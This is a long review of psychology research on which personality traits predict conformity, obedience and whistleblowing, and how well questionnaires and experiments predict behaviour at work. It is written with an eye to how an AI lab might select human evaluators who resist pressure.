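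Eight months later, the researchers telephoned participants for what seemed to be an unrelated opinion survey. The 66 people who answered described their own personality using a list of 40 adjectives. The table shows how each trait correlated with the strongest shock the person had been willing to give.

| Trait | Correlation with obedience | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.54 |
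| Agreeableness | 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.47 |
| Neuroticism | 0.08 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Extraversion | 0.03 | −0.22 to 0.29 |
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

People who placed themselves further to the political right also obeyed more, with a correlation of 0.32.

These figures depend on very few disobedient people. Judging from the obedience rates in the three versions of the show that Bègue and colleagues combined, only about 16 of the 69 people they tried to contact had stopped before the end, so a few unusual individuals among them could change the correlations substantially. The survey also took place eight months after the experiment, and someone who had apparently tortured a stranger on camera might afterwards prefer to think of himself as dutiful and kind. The researchers consider a large effect of this sort unlikely, given the delay and the fair stability of the Big Five, but a lab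 would need to know that a test taken beforehand also predicts who will resist.

Earlier experiments modelled on Milgram's had linked obedience to an assortment of traits, including authoritarianism, trustfulness, hostility and a low desire for control. Bègue and colleagues point out that some of those studies did not meet minimal standards of measurement. They also mention a 2012 experiment in which participants could refuse or report an unethical request, and none of the standard personality measures distinguished those who obeyed from those who disobeyed.

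The result for conscientiousness may not carry over to an oversight role. On the game show, being dutiful meant following the rules and finishing the programme. A conscientious evaluator may feel a duty to follow the test protocol and report accurately, so the same trait could make her more resistant to pressure. The effect of agreeableness is less ambiguous, because agreeable people find it unpleasant to contradict colleagues whatever the rules are.

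### Asking people how conformist they are

A lab could ask people about conformity directly instead of inferring it from broad traits. In 1995, the psychologists Albert Mehrabian and Catherine Stefl published a questionnaire that asks people how far they agree with each of 11 statements. They defined conformity as a willingness to identify with others and imitate them, to give in to avoid conflict, and generally to follow rather than lead. Du, Wang and colleagues (2020) give some example statements in *Resting-State Functional Connectivity of the Punishment Network Associated With Conformity*. Agreeing with "I often rely and act upon the advice of others" raises the score, and agreeing with "I am more independent than conforming in my ways" lowers it.

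The first of these shows that the scale mixes informational influence, such as relying on advice, with normative influence, such as giving in to keep the peace. An evaluator is right to consult a specialist before reporting a strange result, but the questionnaire treats this the same as giving in.

The Conformity Scale's stability is modest. *Psychometric Properties of the Conformity Scale* (Zlobina, 2023) reports on a Russian translation that 30 psychology students completed twice, three weeks apart. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.60, but with only 30 people the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. The animal-counting task BEAST had the same correlation of 0.60 over nine months.

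To test whether the scale measures what it should, Zlobina described 14 situations in which a person disagrees with a group and asked respondents which side they would take. The 78 highest scorers sided with the group in 6.5 situations on average, and the 73 lowest scorers in 5.3. The difference is statistically reliable but small for a comparison between the two ends of the scale. Both measures also rely on what people say about themselves. A respondent who likes to think of herself as independent can describe herself that way on the questionnaire and in the imagined situations, then give way to a real group.

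People seem to be poor judges of their own conformity. Capuano and Chekroun summarise a series of studies in which American students considered themselves less susceptible to social influence than their peers. There is no reason to expect everyone to underestimate their conformity by the same amount, so self-reports may also rank people in the wrong order.

Evidence that personality questionnaires predict observed behaviour is mixed. BEAST scores were somewhat related to how conformist people said they were. In an older experiment with 64 women, those who reported a greater need for approval yielded more when judging sounds. In the Bern study, however, the approval questionnaire predicted little, and a second questionnaire added as a check predicted nothing.

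Some studies that appear to support a personality basis for conformity never observed anyone yielding. DeYoung et al. (2002), for example, measured conformity by socially desirable answers on questionnaires. Someone who claims never to have told a lie may be eager to please, but that is very different from agreeing with a group that two unequal lines match. Even when both measures come from questionnaires, the link can be weak. Bègue and colleagues cite a correlation of only 0.20 between agreeableness and how much people say they value conformity.

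### Which traits recur, and how strongly

The experiments that did observe people yielding or obeying compare as follows.

| Study | What yielding meant | Who yielded more |
|---|---|---|
| Franzen and Mader | Naming the wrong line | People low in openness |
| Kosloff and colleagues | Praising unfunny cartoons | Agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable people |
| Wijenayake and colleagues | Changing a quiz answer | Conscientious and neurotic people |
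| Coppolino Perfumi and colleagues | Following a majority on screen | No trait stood out |
| *Personality and Memory Conformity* | Repeating a false detail | People low in openness, extraversion and neuroticism |
| Bègue and colleagues | Giving stronger shocks | Conscientious and agreeable people |

Conscientiousness appears most often, in three of the six studies, followed by agreeableness and low openness, in two each. The findings on neuroticism go in opposite directions. The two largest samples of people under pressure, in Bern and Italy, showed no effect of either conscientiousness or agreeableness.

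Part of the reason may be that naming a wrong line, praising a dull cartoon and giving a shock are very different ways of yielding. There is little evidence that people who do one also tend to do the others. If they are often different people, no single trait can predict all three well.

The correlations of 0.34 and 0.26 from the game show are probably too high as general estimates. In a sample of 66, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant, so a small study that finds a real but weak effect will tend to overstate it. The Bern study had about a four in five chance of detecting an observed correlation of 0.2, but it found nothing for the same two traits, though its test was cruder. Together, the results suggest a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 for the best of these traits, more likely in the lower half of that range. If the correlation is 0.2, about 56% of people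 who score below average on agreeableness would yield less than average, compared with 50% by chance.

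## Who speaks up against wrongdoing at a cost to themselves?

People who speak up against wrongdoing tend to be more outgoing than people who stay silent, and more confident that they can handle difficult situations. These differences are modest, and studies disagree about most other traits, even honesty. The results depend partly on whether researchers study imagined, remembered or real cases, and on which step of the decision they measure.

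People who resist the group in a conformity experiment risk almost nothing. The situations studied in research on moral courage and whistleblowing are closer to an oversight role, because people who object may lose money, friends or a job. However, those situations involve wrongdoing, while most disputes about an AI model are honest disagreements.

### From noticing a wrong to reporting it

Suppose the release manager has removed the evaluator's finding from a report that the public will rely on. Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer (2024), in *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, divide the decision she faces into four phases:

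- detecting the change and interpreting it as wrong, when it might be routine editing
- taking personal responsibility, which is easier to avoid if six colleagues have read the same report
- considering the possible responses and choosing one, such as confronting the manager or writing to the board
- weighing the costs and benefits of acting.

The phases can overlap, repeat or change order. She might work out what she would lose by reporting before deciding whether to look into the matter. Or she might fail to think of anything useful to do and conclude that reporting was never her responsibility.

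Each phase requires different traits. Noticing the missing finding takes attentiveness and mentioning it takes boldness, and a person may have one without the other. A trait that helps with only one phase therefore has a limited effect on whether someone reports the problem. If the evaluator has an independent 70% chance of getting through each of the four phases, she will report the problem 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time. Raising her chance of noticing it to 80% increases that only to 27%.

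Most people who see wrongdoing do not report it. In surveys that Fischer and colleagues cite, 26% of the employees at a military base who had observed wrongdoing reported it, as did 39% of the Australian public servants who had observed it.

They count only voluntary disclosures to outsiders as whistleblowing. An evaluator who tells the launch committee about a dangerous model is doing her job, so their definition excludes her. Because her job description already makes her responsible, at least on paper, the traits that lead bystanders to take responsibility may matter less for her.

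### People with awards for moral courage

For *Personality Characteristics of Morally Courageous Individuals*, Baumert, Sckopke and colleagues (2026) recruited 54 winners of public awards for moral courage and 48 people who nominated themselves as having shown it, all in Germany and Austria. They compared both groups' personalities with those of 323 demographically similar people who said they had never shown moral courage, and with typical scores for the German population.

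The researchers used HEXACO, a standard model that describes personality using six broad traits. It resembles the Big Five but adds honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Of the six traits, only extraversion consistently distinguished the courageous groups from the comparison group.

The courageous also differed in narrower traits. They were more alert to moral questions, quicker to anger, less inclined to avoid risk and less socially anxious, and they attached less moral importance to loyalty and authority. Low social anxiety is the most relevant of these to normative influence, since someone who worries less about disapproval has less to fear from disagreeing with colleagues. Low regard for loyalty and authority is awkward for an employer, because it needs evaluators to keep secrets as well as challenge managers.

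However, these people filled in the questionnaires after they had acted, so their actions may have caused some of the differences. An award winner has probably received praise and may have given speeches and interviews, which could make anyone less anxious around other people. She may also describe herself as sensitive to injustice because she has a reputation for noticing it. If her superiors punished her, she may have lost respect for authority only then. An employer would be testing applicants who have not yet had these experiences.

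The way people entered the study could also exaggerate extraversion. Award committees can only honour people they hear about, and a shy person is less likely to nominate herself. Someone who quietly persuaded her boss to correct a false report would probably be in neither group.

Leaving out the people in between also makes a trait look more predictive than it is. Suppose extraversion correlates at 0.2 with a lasting tendency to act courageously, and both follow a bell curve. A researcher who compares the most courageous 1% of people with an equal number from the less courageous half would find a correlation of about 0.33. But an employer's applicants include the people in between. If it hired only from the most extraverted tenth of the population, about 2% of its recruits would be among the most courageous 1%, compared with 1% if it hired at random.

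A comparison group is still much better than none. *Whistle-blowers*, a study of potential whistle-blowers in health care, linked their self-rated moral courage to extraversion, self-esteem and social responsibility. Without a comparison group, it could not show whether they differed from the rest of their profession in these traits.

### A week of everyday wrongdoing

In an earlier study, *Personality processes of everyday moral courage*, Baumert, Mentrup and colleagues (2023) avoided the timing problem by giving German adults personality questionnaires first, then contacting them twice a day for a week. Participants described any norm violation they had witnessed, provided they were neither victim nor culprit, and said whether they had intervened. Of the 1,108 participants, 678 reported 1,965 violations. They intervened in 647 of these, about a third, usually by speaking to the culprit.

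About 30% of the variation in whether people intervened came from differences between individuals. Some of that may reflect circumstances rather than personality, since a person who sees the same rude colleague every day has the same reasons to act or stay silent each time. Even if all of it reflected personality, a perfect personality test would correlate with a single decision to intervene at only about √0.30 = 0.55. Real tests will do much worse, so a trait can be fairly important and still correlate only weakly with one act.

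The researchers had predicted which trait would matter at each step:

| Step | Trait | Did it predict intervening? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and interpreting | Moral attentiveness, or seeing everyday events in moral terms | No |
| Taking responsibility | Moral disengagement, or excusing behaviour that conflicts with one's principles | Yes, people high in it intervened less |
| Choosing a response | Self-efficacy, or confidence in one's ability to solve problems | Yes, people high in it intervened more |
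| Weighing costs | Risk avoidance | No |

Self-efficacy was the strongest of these. The study's figures imply that people one standard deviation below average in self-efficacy intervened in roughly 26% of cases, compared with roughly 41% for those one standard deviation above. Among the six HEXACO traits, only extraversion predicted intervention. It had also distinguished the award winners.

Moral attentiveness and risk avoidance had also distinguished the award winners, but neither predicted intervention here. The step model offers an explanation for moral attentiveness. Attentive people reported more violations, so the trait may affect whether someone notices a wrong, which must happen before they can intervene. Risk avoidance may have made little difference because participants rated most of the incidents as not very risky. Acting courageously may also have made the award winners more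 attentive and less cautious, but the two studies cannot establish whether it did.

When people thought a situation was dangerous, they were less likely to confront the culprit but more likely to call in other people or the authorities. An evaluator who avoids confronting the release manager may therefore still be willing to write to the board.

All of this relies on participants' own reports. They may have forgotten or left out occasions when they did nothing, and they became more likely to report intervening as the week went on.

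### A game about stolen donations

Experiments can check what people actually do. Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016), in *Business Ethics in Organizations*, paired 222 students at a German university as managers and employees. Each pair earned 10 units of play money per round for counting digits, 6 for the manager and 4 for the employee, with eight units worth one euro. From the sixth of 16 rounds, the manager also received 10 units to pass on to a real charity for South African children who had lost their parents to HIV. The manager could instead keep this money for the pair, split the same way.

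Only the employee could report this to the imaginary company's headquarters. If she did, the charity received that round's donation and all later ones, but the pair split up and her pay fell to 3 units a round. An employee who reported in round six gave up 4 units immediately and 5 in each of the ten remaining rounds, or €6.75 in total. The average participant earned about €15.50.

In 88 pairs the manager kept the donation at least once, and 33 of the 88 employees eventually reported it. Only ten did so straight away. The other 23 accepted the money at first and reported the manager later, when doing so cost them less. For example, reporting in round 14 cost 14 units, or €1.75.

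The employees who reported averaged 3.38 on a five-point scale of honesty-humility, and those who stayed silent averaged 3.00. The difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30, but in a sample of 88 the true value could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.48. The participants also took the personality test after the game, so a student who had just spent ten rounds sharing money meant for orphans might have hesitated to agree that she would never accept a bribe.

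Honesty-humility may also have predicted reporting for a reason largely unrelated to social pressure. The students sat in separate cubicles and never learned who their partners were, so nobody could show disapproval, and the main obstacle to reporting was the money. The parts of honesty-humility that predicted reporting were fairness and a lack of greed, which fits this explanation.

### Conflicting correlations

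Fischer and colleagues collected results like this one and found little agreement among them. Two of the studies measured most of the same traits. In one, by Bjørkelo and colleagues, about 500 Norwegian municipal employees said whether they had ever blown the whistle. In the other, by Bocchiaro and colleagues, students could tell an ethics committee about a researcher's unethical request.

| Trait | Correlation with recalled whistleblowing | Correlation with reporting the researcher |
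|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Openness | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Honesty-humility | Not measured | 0.02 |

None of the correlations in the last column was statistically significant. The correlation for honesty-humility was 0.02, compared with 0.30 in the donation game. Fischer and colleagues attribute the nonsignificant results to small samples, differences in method and a lack of theory, which had led researchers to pick traits rather arbitrarily. They think personality probably does matter.

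Two of them then ran a larger study, *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2025), in which 724 people took a 60-question HEXACO personality test. A week later, the participants imagined being a doctor in an overcrowded hospital that was cutting costs and sending patients home very early. They chose whether to disclose this and, if so, whether to tell someone inside or outside the organisation.

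The six traits together explained only 3% of the variation in the choice to disclose, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17 (√0.03) for a single score. Honesty-humility, which the researchers had expected to matter, had no clear effect on this choice, but people who scored higher on it were more likely to choose an internal channel. A lab might welcome that, but the finding was exploratory, and the six traits explained only 4% of the variation in the choice of channel.

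A doctor who only imagines disclosing wrongdoing faces no angry colleagues and cannot lose her job over it, so traits that help people cope with such threats have little opportunity to affect her answer. Stated intentions are also an uncertain guide to action.

Personality seemed to matter more when people described their own past. For the doctoral thesis *Personality and Whistleblowing* (Fischer, 2023), 874 people took a HEXACO personality test. Those who worked under a supervisor also said whether they had ever observed wrongdoing by their employer, and about a third had. Roughly half of these had reported it to somebody who could act, mostly within the organisation. The six HEXACO traits explained 15% of the variation in who reported it, five times as much as in the hospital scenario.

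Part of that gap is due to the small sample. Only about 190 people had seen wrongdoing and answered the question about reporting, and in a group that size, six irrelevant traits would be expected to explain about 4% of the variation by chance. The rest may be because actual cases are more realistic. It may also be because people took the test afterwards, since someone who remembers reporting her employer may rate herself as more honest and dutiful as a result.

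The thesis could also help resolve some of the conflict, because it separated noticing wrongdoing from reporting it. Agreeable people were less likely to say they had observed wrongdoing, perhaps because they judged doubtful practices more mildly. Among those who had observed it, agreeableness did not clearly affect whether they reported it. The Norwegian study recorded only whether people had blown the whistle, and its full analysis linked whistleblowing to low agreeableness. Fischer suggests that the agreeable Norwegians may have noticed less wrongdoing.

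Conscientiousness, by contrast, had no clear effect on noticing but was the strongest predictor of reporting. People one point higher on the five-point scale had about 2.2 times the odds of having reported what they saw. On the French game show, more conscientious people had given stronger shocks. Both results make sense if conscientious people do what they see as their duty, which was to follow the host's instructions on the show and to protect others when they reported. But this explanation is speculation after the fact, and conscientiousness had no clear effect in the hospital scenario.

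### Are dissenters bitter complainers?

Managers sometimes suspect that people who object are venting frustration. Moisuc, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Individual differences in social control*, tested this idea in four studies with 1,003 people in Austria and France. They examined whether people who confront wrongdoers are more like a "bitter complainer", who is aggressive, low in self-esteem and poorly accepted by others, or a "well-adjusted leader", who is sociable, responsible and secure.

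Participants imagined witnessing various offences and said how likely they were to express disapproval. The offences ranged from minor ones, such as dropping a tissue beside a bin, to serious ones, such as a man hitting his three-year-old son in the face at a zoo.

People who said they would be more likely to speak up scored higher on social responsibility (a correlation of 0.30), self-direction (0.24), acceptance by their peers (0.20) and extraversion (0.12), and were somewhat better paid. Self-esteem was not reliably related to speaking up. Aggressiveness was unrelated to it, with correlations of 0.05 and 0.02 in the two samples that measured it. These results fit the leader much better than the complainer, though the correlations are small and most of these people would not stand out as leaders.

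However, participants only imagined how they would react, so their wish to see themselves as responsible could have shaped both measures, as with the Conformity Scale. In one sample, people who tended to describe themselves in flattering terms were more likely to say they would speak up, but another sample showed no such link. The offenders were also mostly strangers in public places, who could not block a participant's promotion or exclude them from meetings.

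A person who speaks up at work may become bitter because of how they are treated afterwards. In Fischer's thesis, 61 of the 90 people who answered questions about the aftermath of their report had experienced at least one form of retaliation, most often colleagues or managers withholding information from them. A manager who meets a resentful employee after such treatment could easily think that resentment led the employee to speak up, when it came from the retaliation.

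Being angry about a specific wrong seems to help people speak up, but being an angry person in general may not. Moisuc and colleagues found no link between speaking up and a general tendency to be angry, although the award winners were prone to anger. Moisuc and colleagues' participants did say they would speak up more if the particular offence outraged them, and people in the diary study intervened more often when an incident made them angry. An employer would find it hard to measure in advance how angry a specific wrong would make a candidate.

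### What recurs and what depends on the method

Extraversion is the broad personality trait most often linked to speaking up. It was higher among the award winners, and it predicted everyday intervention, recalled whistleblowing in Norway and imagined confrontations with strangers. It did not clearly predict reporting in the hospital scenario or in Fischer's thesis. Extraversion may help because it makes it easier to confront someone face to face, which was how most people intervened in the diary study. If so, it may matter less for an evaluator who objects in writing.

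Confidence in one's ability to act is another recurring predictor, though studies use different names for it. Self-efficacy predicted intervention in the diary study, and self-direction did in the French questionnaires. Another study in the collection by Fischer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between recalled whistleblowing and *proactive personality*, a tendency to change one's surroundings instead of adapting to them. Liking oneself does not seem to be enough, since self-esteem had no reliable effect.

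The results for honesty-humility conflict most. It predicted reporting in the donation game and in Fischer's thesis, but not in the hospital scenario or the ethics-committee experiment, and it did not consistently distinguish the award winners. Participants in the donation game profited from staying silent, while the doctor in the hospital scenario gained nothing by it. Honesty-humility may therefore matter mainly when people profit from silence, as an evaluator with shares in the lab would. Nobody has tested this by changing only the reward for silence.

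Differences in method can therefore explain a good deal of the conflict, but it's impossible to say how much because the studies differed in several ways at once, including what counted as speaking up, what people stood to lose by it and whether the personality test came before or after. Chance must explain some of it too. If the true correlation between honesty-humility and reporting were 0.15, two studies of 88 people each could easily find 0.02 and 0.30.

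## Do stated intentions and experiments foretell behaviour at work?

What people say they would do under pressure is a poor guide to what they do, partly because nearly everyone gives the admirable answer. Experiments that put people under real pressure are more informative, but they mostly show how a typical person reacts to a situation. Very few studies have tested whether people who resist in an experiment also resist at work, which is what an employer needs to know.

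An AI lab could ask an applicant what she would do if a manager wanted to remove her finding from a report, or it could stage such a situation and watch her. Either method is useful only if it predicts how she would act after two years in the job.

### What people predict of themselves

The ethics-committee experiment described earlier shows that what people say they would do can differ greatly from what people do. A researcher asked 149 Dutch students to help him recruit others for a plainly unethical study. 114 (77%) complied, 21 (14%) refused and 14 (9%) reported him to the committee. Of another 138 people asked to predict what they would do, only 4% thought they would obey.

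Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, found a similar gap between what people said they would do and what students did in Palermo. A psychologist paid each student €4, then said that earlier participants in his sensory deprivation research had suffered anxiety, depression and hallucinations after 24 hours of isolation, and that he had not let some of them stop when they asked. He now wanted to isolate people for 72 hours, and he admitted that his career mattered more to him than their safety. He asked the student to write an enthusiastic message for the university newspaper that left out the dangers. Only 21 of 100 students refused, whereas 86 of another 100 who just read a description of the situation said they would refuse.

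The question may have caused some of this gap. As Bocchiaro and Zimbardo acknowledge, asking people what they would do hints that something is wrong and that they ought to act. The students in the room had no such hint. They had also already taken the money, and they had to contradict a man standing in front of them. An evaluator at a launch meeting is in much the same position, since nobody tells her that she ought to object.

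Answers like these can't identify the people who will resist, even if everyone is sincere. Suppose the same 100 people had both answered the question and received the request, with the percentages found in Palermo. At best, all 21 who refused would be among the 86 who had said they would. If an employer hired only from those 86, 24% of the people hired would refuse, compared with 21% if it hired at random. The correlation between prediction and conduct could not exceed 0.21, or about 0.11 with the Dutch percentages. Job applicants have even more reason to give the admirable answer.

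Watching what people do avoids this problem, but a refusal can be hard to interpret too. In another version of the Palermo experiment, two women posing as participants objected before the student had to decide, and 76% of students then refused. One student explained that they would have written the message if the women had not opposed it, so this student refused by conforming. In a third version, anyone who wrote the message would also have to attend a series of long meetings, and 59% refused. One of these students thought the research was valuable but did not want to go to the meetings. A lab that only counted refusals would score all of these people as independent.

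The students also filled in a questionnaire on right-wing authoritarianism, which includes deference to established authorities. Those who obeyed scored higher, a difference equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17 among the 500 students who faced the request. That is weak for a trait so closely connected with obedience, but similar to the best results for broad personality traits.

### An imagined theft and a staged one

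The traits that predict what people say they would do can also differ from those that predict what they actually do. Two studies examined the same set of traits in people responding to a theft. In the first, participants read about a theft and said whether they would intervene. Their willingness was related to self-efficacy, social anxiety and moral disengagement. In the second, the researchers staged a theft and watched what participants did. Of the traits measured, only *beneficiary sensitivity* predicted who intervened. This is how strongly a person reacts to profiting from an injustice done to someone else.

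One explanation is that the first study, like the test of the Conformity Scale, compared two descriptions by the same person. If so, the diary study by Baumert and colleagues is also weaker evidence. Self-efficacy and moral disengagement did predict everyday intervention in that study, but the participants reported their own interventions.

However, the staged theft may have missed real effects. Each participant had one chance to intervene, and in the diary study only about 30% of the variation in single decisions came from lasting differences between people. A trait that correlates at 0.3 with a person's general tendency to intervene would therefore correlate with one decision at about 0.3 × √0.30 = 0.16. Another staged theft, in which anger but not guilt was linked to intervening, had 68 participants. A study of that size would detect a correlation of 0.16 only about a quarter of the time.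 The result for beneficiary sensitivity also needs repeating, because several traits were tested.

The two thefts show that a lab cannot validate a questionnaire by checking it against what the same applicants say they would do, but they do not prove that self-efficacy is useless for selection.

### Intentions and actions among employees

Research on whistleblowing relies heavily on imagined cases because real ones are rare and employers seldom welcome researchers who ask about them. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of whistleblowing intentions. Of these, 54% asked participants to respond to a hypothetical scenario, 32% asked about general views, and only 14% dealt with past events.

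*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) is a meta-analysis that pools 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 people in total. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to the intention to blow the whistle than to actually doing it. Studies that use imagined cases may therefore make whistleblowing look more predictable than it is.

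But their analysis cannot show how much worse a personality test would do with real cases. As Fischer points out, it contained no personality traits, only demographic facts such as age and gender and mixed characteristics such as job satisfaction. Job satisfaction, at least, was an exception to the overall pattern. Its correlation was −0.01 with intending to report and 0.19 with having reported.

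Bjørkelo and Bye suggest in *On the Appropriatness of Research Design* that the timing of the measurements may explain some of these differences. In studies of real cases, like the one of award winners, researchers usually question people after they have acted. A whistleblower who is still at the company may be satisfied because her complaint worked. Timing may also explain why threats of retaliation seemed to reduce people's intention to report but not their actual reporting. An employee who reported her manager two years ago and suffered nothing will now say that the risk is low, even if she was terrified at the time.

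Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found only two studies that had measured both intention and action, with an average correlation of 0.05. Two studies are weak evidence that stated intentions are worthless, and one of them, described by Bjørkelo and Bye, might mislead because it compared present intentions with past actions. Employees of fast-food restaurants said whether they would report a colleague for taking or giving away French fries, and whether they had reported anyone for this in the past year. The two answers correlated at 0.18, but employees who had been punished for a report might well have decided never to make another. In a separate study of bank staff, those who had blown the whistle before were somewhat less willing to do so in an imagined case, with a correlation of −0.20.

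A better study would ask employees whether they would report wrongdoing, wait until some of them come across it, and see what they do. Bjørkelo and Bye searched for such a study in 2012 and found none. Of 40 publications since 2005 that cited the meta-analysis, 15 studied intentions and 8 studied actual reporting, but none connected the two.

### Where real and imagined cases agree

*Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021) surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia about real and imagined cases of serious fraud or corruption. Those who had suspected such a case at their current company said whether they had reported it. The others imagined one and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

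Of the 233 employees who answered about a real case, 42% had reported it. The 935 who answered about an imagined case gave an average rating of 3.35, not far above the midpoint, "undecided", which more than a third chose. They were much more cautious in predicting their own behaviour than the students in Palermo, perhaps because people with jobs have a better idea of how reporting can harm the person who does it.

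Largely the same factors mattered in both groups. Employees who feared retaliation were less likely to report, and those whose companies had measures such as a code of conduct, training or a compliance officer were more likely to. Gender, rank and length of service had no clear effect in either group. The estimated effects of age were similar in the two groups (0.10 and 0.07 points per age band). The effect was clear only for intentions, but the group with real cases was too small to confirm an effect of that size.

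The two groups differed more in how strongly fear affected them. One extra point on a five-point scale of fear lowered the rating for imagined cases by 0.08. For real cases, which Oelrich scored as 1 for silence and 5 for a report, it lowered the score by 0.32, equivalent to an eight-percentage-point drop in the chance of reporting. Oelrich concludes that people underestimate how much fear will influence them.

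That comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because scores that can only be 1 or 5 spread more widely than ratings that can fall in between. After adjusting for the spread, fear still had about twice as much effect in real cases. The compliance measures also appeared to have twice as much effect in real cases, but the same adjustment makes their effects in the two groups nearly equal. Memory may also distort the result for fear, since people who kept quiet may remember being more afraid than they were because it excuses their silence.

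People may misjudge other influences on their behaviour as well. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes research by Dungan, Young and Waytz in which participants seemed to greatly overestimate the influence of organisational factors and were poor at predicting the importance of loyalty and concern for others. This is almost the reverse of Oelrich's finding that employees underrate their circumstances. Both findings could be right, since the studies used different methods, but neither gives an employer reason to trust an applicant's account of what would influence her.

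Imagined cases are therefore a reasonable way to find out which working conditions encourage people to report. Oelrich's survey can't show whether a person's stated intention predicts what they will do, because different people answered about the real and imagined cases. It also did not examine personality.

### Averages carry over better than rankings

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of self-description by observing behaviour directly, but people may behave differently at work. In 2012 Gregory Mitchell compared 217 pairs of laboratory and field results drawn from 82 meta-analyses. The sizes of laboratory and field effects correlated at 0.89 in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, but at 0.53 in social psychology, which includes research on conformity and obedience. About a quarter of the social psychology effects went in opposite directions in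 the laboratory and the field. Large laboratory effects were replicated in the field more reliably than small ones, which is encouraging for research on group pressure because its effects tend to be large.

Mitchell's correlations compare experimental results, though, and an AI lab needs to compare people. A correlation of 0.89 means that if one practice improves performance more than another in the laboratory, it will usually do so in the field too. It doesn't show whether the people who performed best in the laboratory will perform best at work.

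For example, suppose that 40 out of 100 people give in to a group in an experiment, and that 40 of the same 100 give in at work. The experiment has predicted the average exactly, but if the two tendencies are unrelated, only about 16 people will give in both times. If an employer hired the 60 who resisted in the experiment, 24 of them would give in at work. That is 40%, the same rate as without the test. If the two outcomes correlated at 0.3, about 17 of the 60 would give in, or 28%. The average is the same in both cases, so only a study that follows the same people from the experiment to work can distinguish them.

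In research published in 2019, the economists Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez had participants play several economic games used to measure generosity, trust and cooperation. They then observed how the same participants responded to real requests for help or donations, and asked them about their past behaviour. Choices in the games explained little of how participants responded to the requests or of their reported past behaviour. The researchers also reviewed earlier studies, which had produced mixed results.

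Noise could account for part of this failure. In the retest study described earlier, people's scores on a set of economic games had a reliability of only 0.44. A single decision to help a stranger is probably even less reliable. If its reliability is 0.2, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √(0.44 × 0.2), or about 0.15. The game score would still correlate with people's general conduct at 0.5 × √0.44, or about 0.33, which could be useful to an employer. But the 0.2 and 0.5 are assumed, and the observed results would look much the same if the games measured nothing that matters outside them.

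Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez studied generosity and cooperation rather than resistance to social pressure. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent study for conformity, in which researchers would test people in a version of Asch's experiment and then record their behaviour at work for several years.

### Two dangerous orders in hospitals

Experiments at people's real jobs avoid some of the artificiality. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published a study in which an unknown "Dr Smith" telephoned nurses who were on duty alone. He told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of Astroten, a harmless, made-up drug. The label gave the maximum daily dose as 10 milligrams. Hospital rules prohibited giving medicine on a telephone order, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the drug, and an observer then stopped them.

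Predictions differed from behaviour here as well. Hofling's group described the same situation to 12 other qualified nurses and 21 student nurses, and 31 of the 33 said they would not have given the drug.

In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a similar study with a very different result. Only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give an overdose that a doctor had ordered by telephone. They changed several conditions. The drug was Valium, which the nurses knew well enough to recognise that the dose was excessive, and they could consult colleagues. The caller used the name of a doctor at the hospital, which might have been expected to make them more obedient. Nurses' attitudes to doctors may also have changed in the intervening decade.

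The difference between 21 of 22 and 2 of 18 is far too large to be due to chance. But so much changed at once that nobody can say how much of it came from familiarity with the drug and how much from having someone to ask. Many of the nurses who obeyed the first order would presumably have questioned the second, so the difference doesn't show that the second group had more independent personalities.

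Neither study could have helped a hospital choose which nurses to hire. Only one person resisted in the first and only two went along in the second, too few to compare with the rest. An exercise distinguishes best between people when about half of them resist, so a lab that wanted to use a staged situation for selection would first have to test it on volunteers and adjust its difficulty. The most dramatic scenario would probably not be the most informative.

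Medical simulations are closer to what such an exercise might look like. In 2016, Daniel Raemer and his colleagues published an experiment in which practising anaesthetists had reasons to challenge teammates during a simulated operation. Some had first attended a workshop on speaking up, but they did not speak up detectably more than the others. In discussions afterwards, participants said uncertainty about the problem and respect for the other person's experience had held them back. Knowing the other person could make it harder or easier to object.

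These anaesthetists used their own expertise on a realistic problem, so the simulation is a better model for an oversight role than comparing lines on a card. But they knew it was a simulation, and the study did not cover their behaviour in their own operating theatres. It shows what makes speaking up difficult, but not whether the doctors who challenged an actor also challenge their surgeons.

### How a job at an AI lab differs

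None of these experiments involved AI evaluators, so any prediction about how evaluators will behave is an inference from other settings. Some features of the job should make resistance harder than it was in the laboratory, and others should make it easier.

An evaluator works with the same people for months or years, whereas most participants in conformity experiments met the others in their group only once. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) combined 22 experiments, with 4,316 participants in total, on how people's relationship to a wrongdoer affects their willingness to report. People were less willing to report someone they felt close to, by 0.46 standard deviations. A typical person who imagined reporting a close colleague was less willing than about 68% of those who imagined reporting a distant one.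 People were also more willing to report someone near their own rank than someone far above it, by 0.34 standard deviations. The experiments all measured stated intentions, which have the weaknesses already described. If the results hold for real conduct, an evaluator would find it hardest to oppose a senior manager who is also a friend.

Long working relationships may make it easier to resist pressure in one respect, because they give people more time. A participant in Asch's experiment had a few seconds to answer, but an evaluator who says nothing on Monday can go back to the manager on Tuesday, or first raise her doubt privately with the colleague she trusts most. A 20-minute experiment can't measure this delayed resistance.

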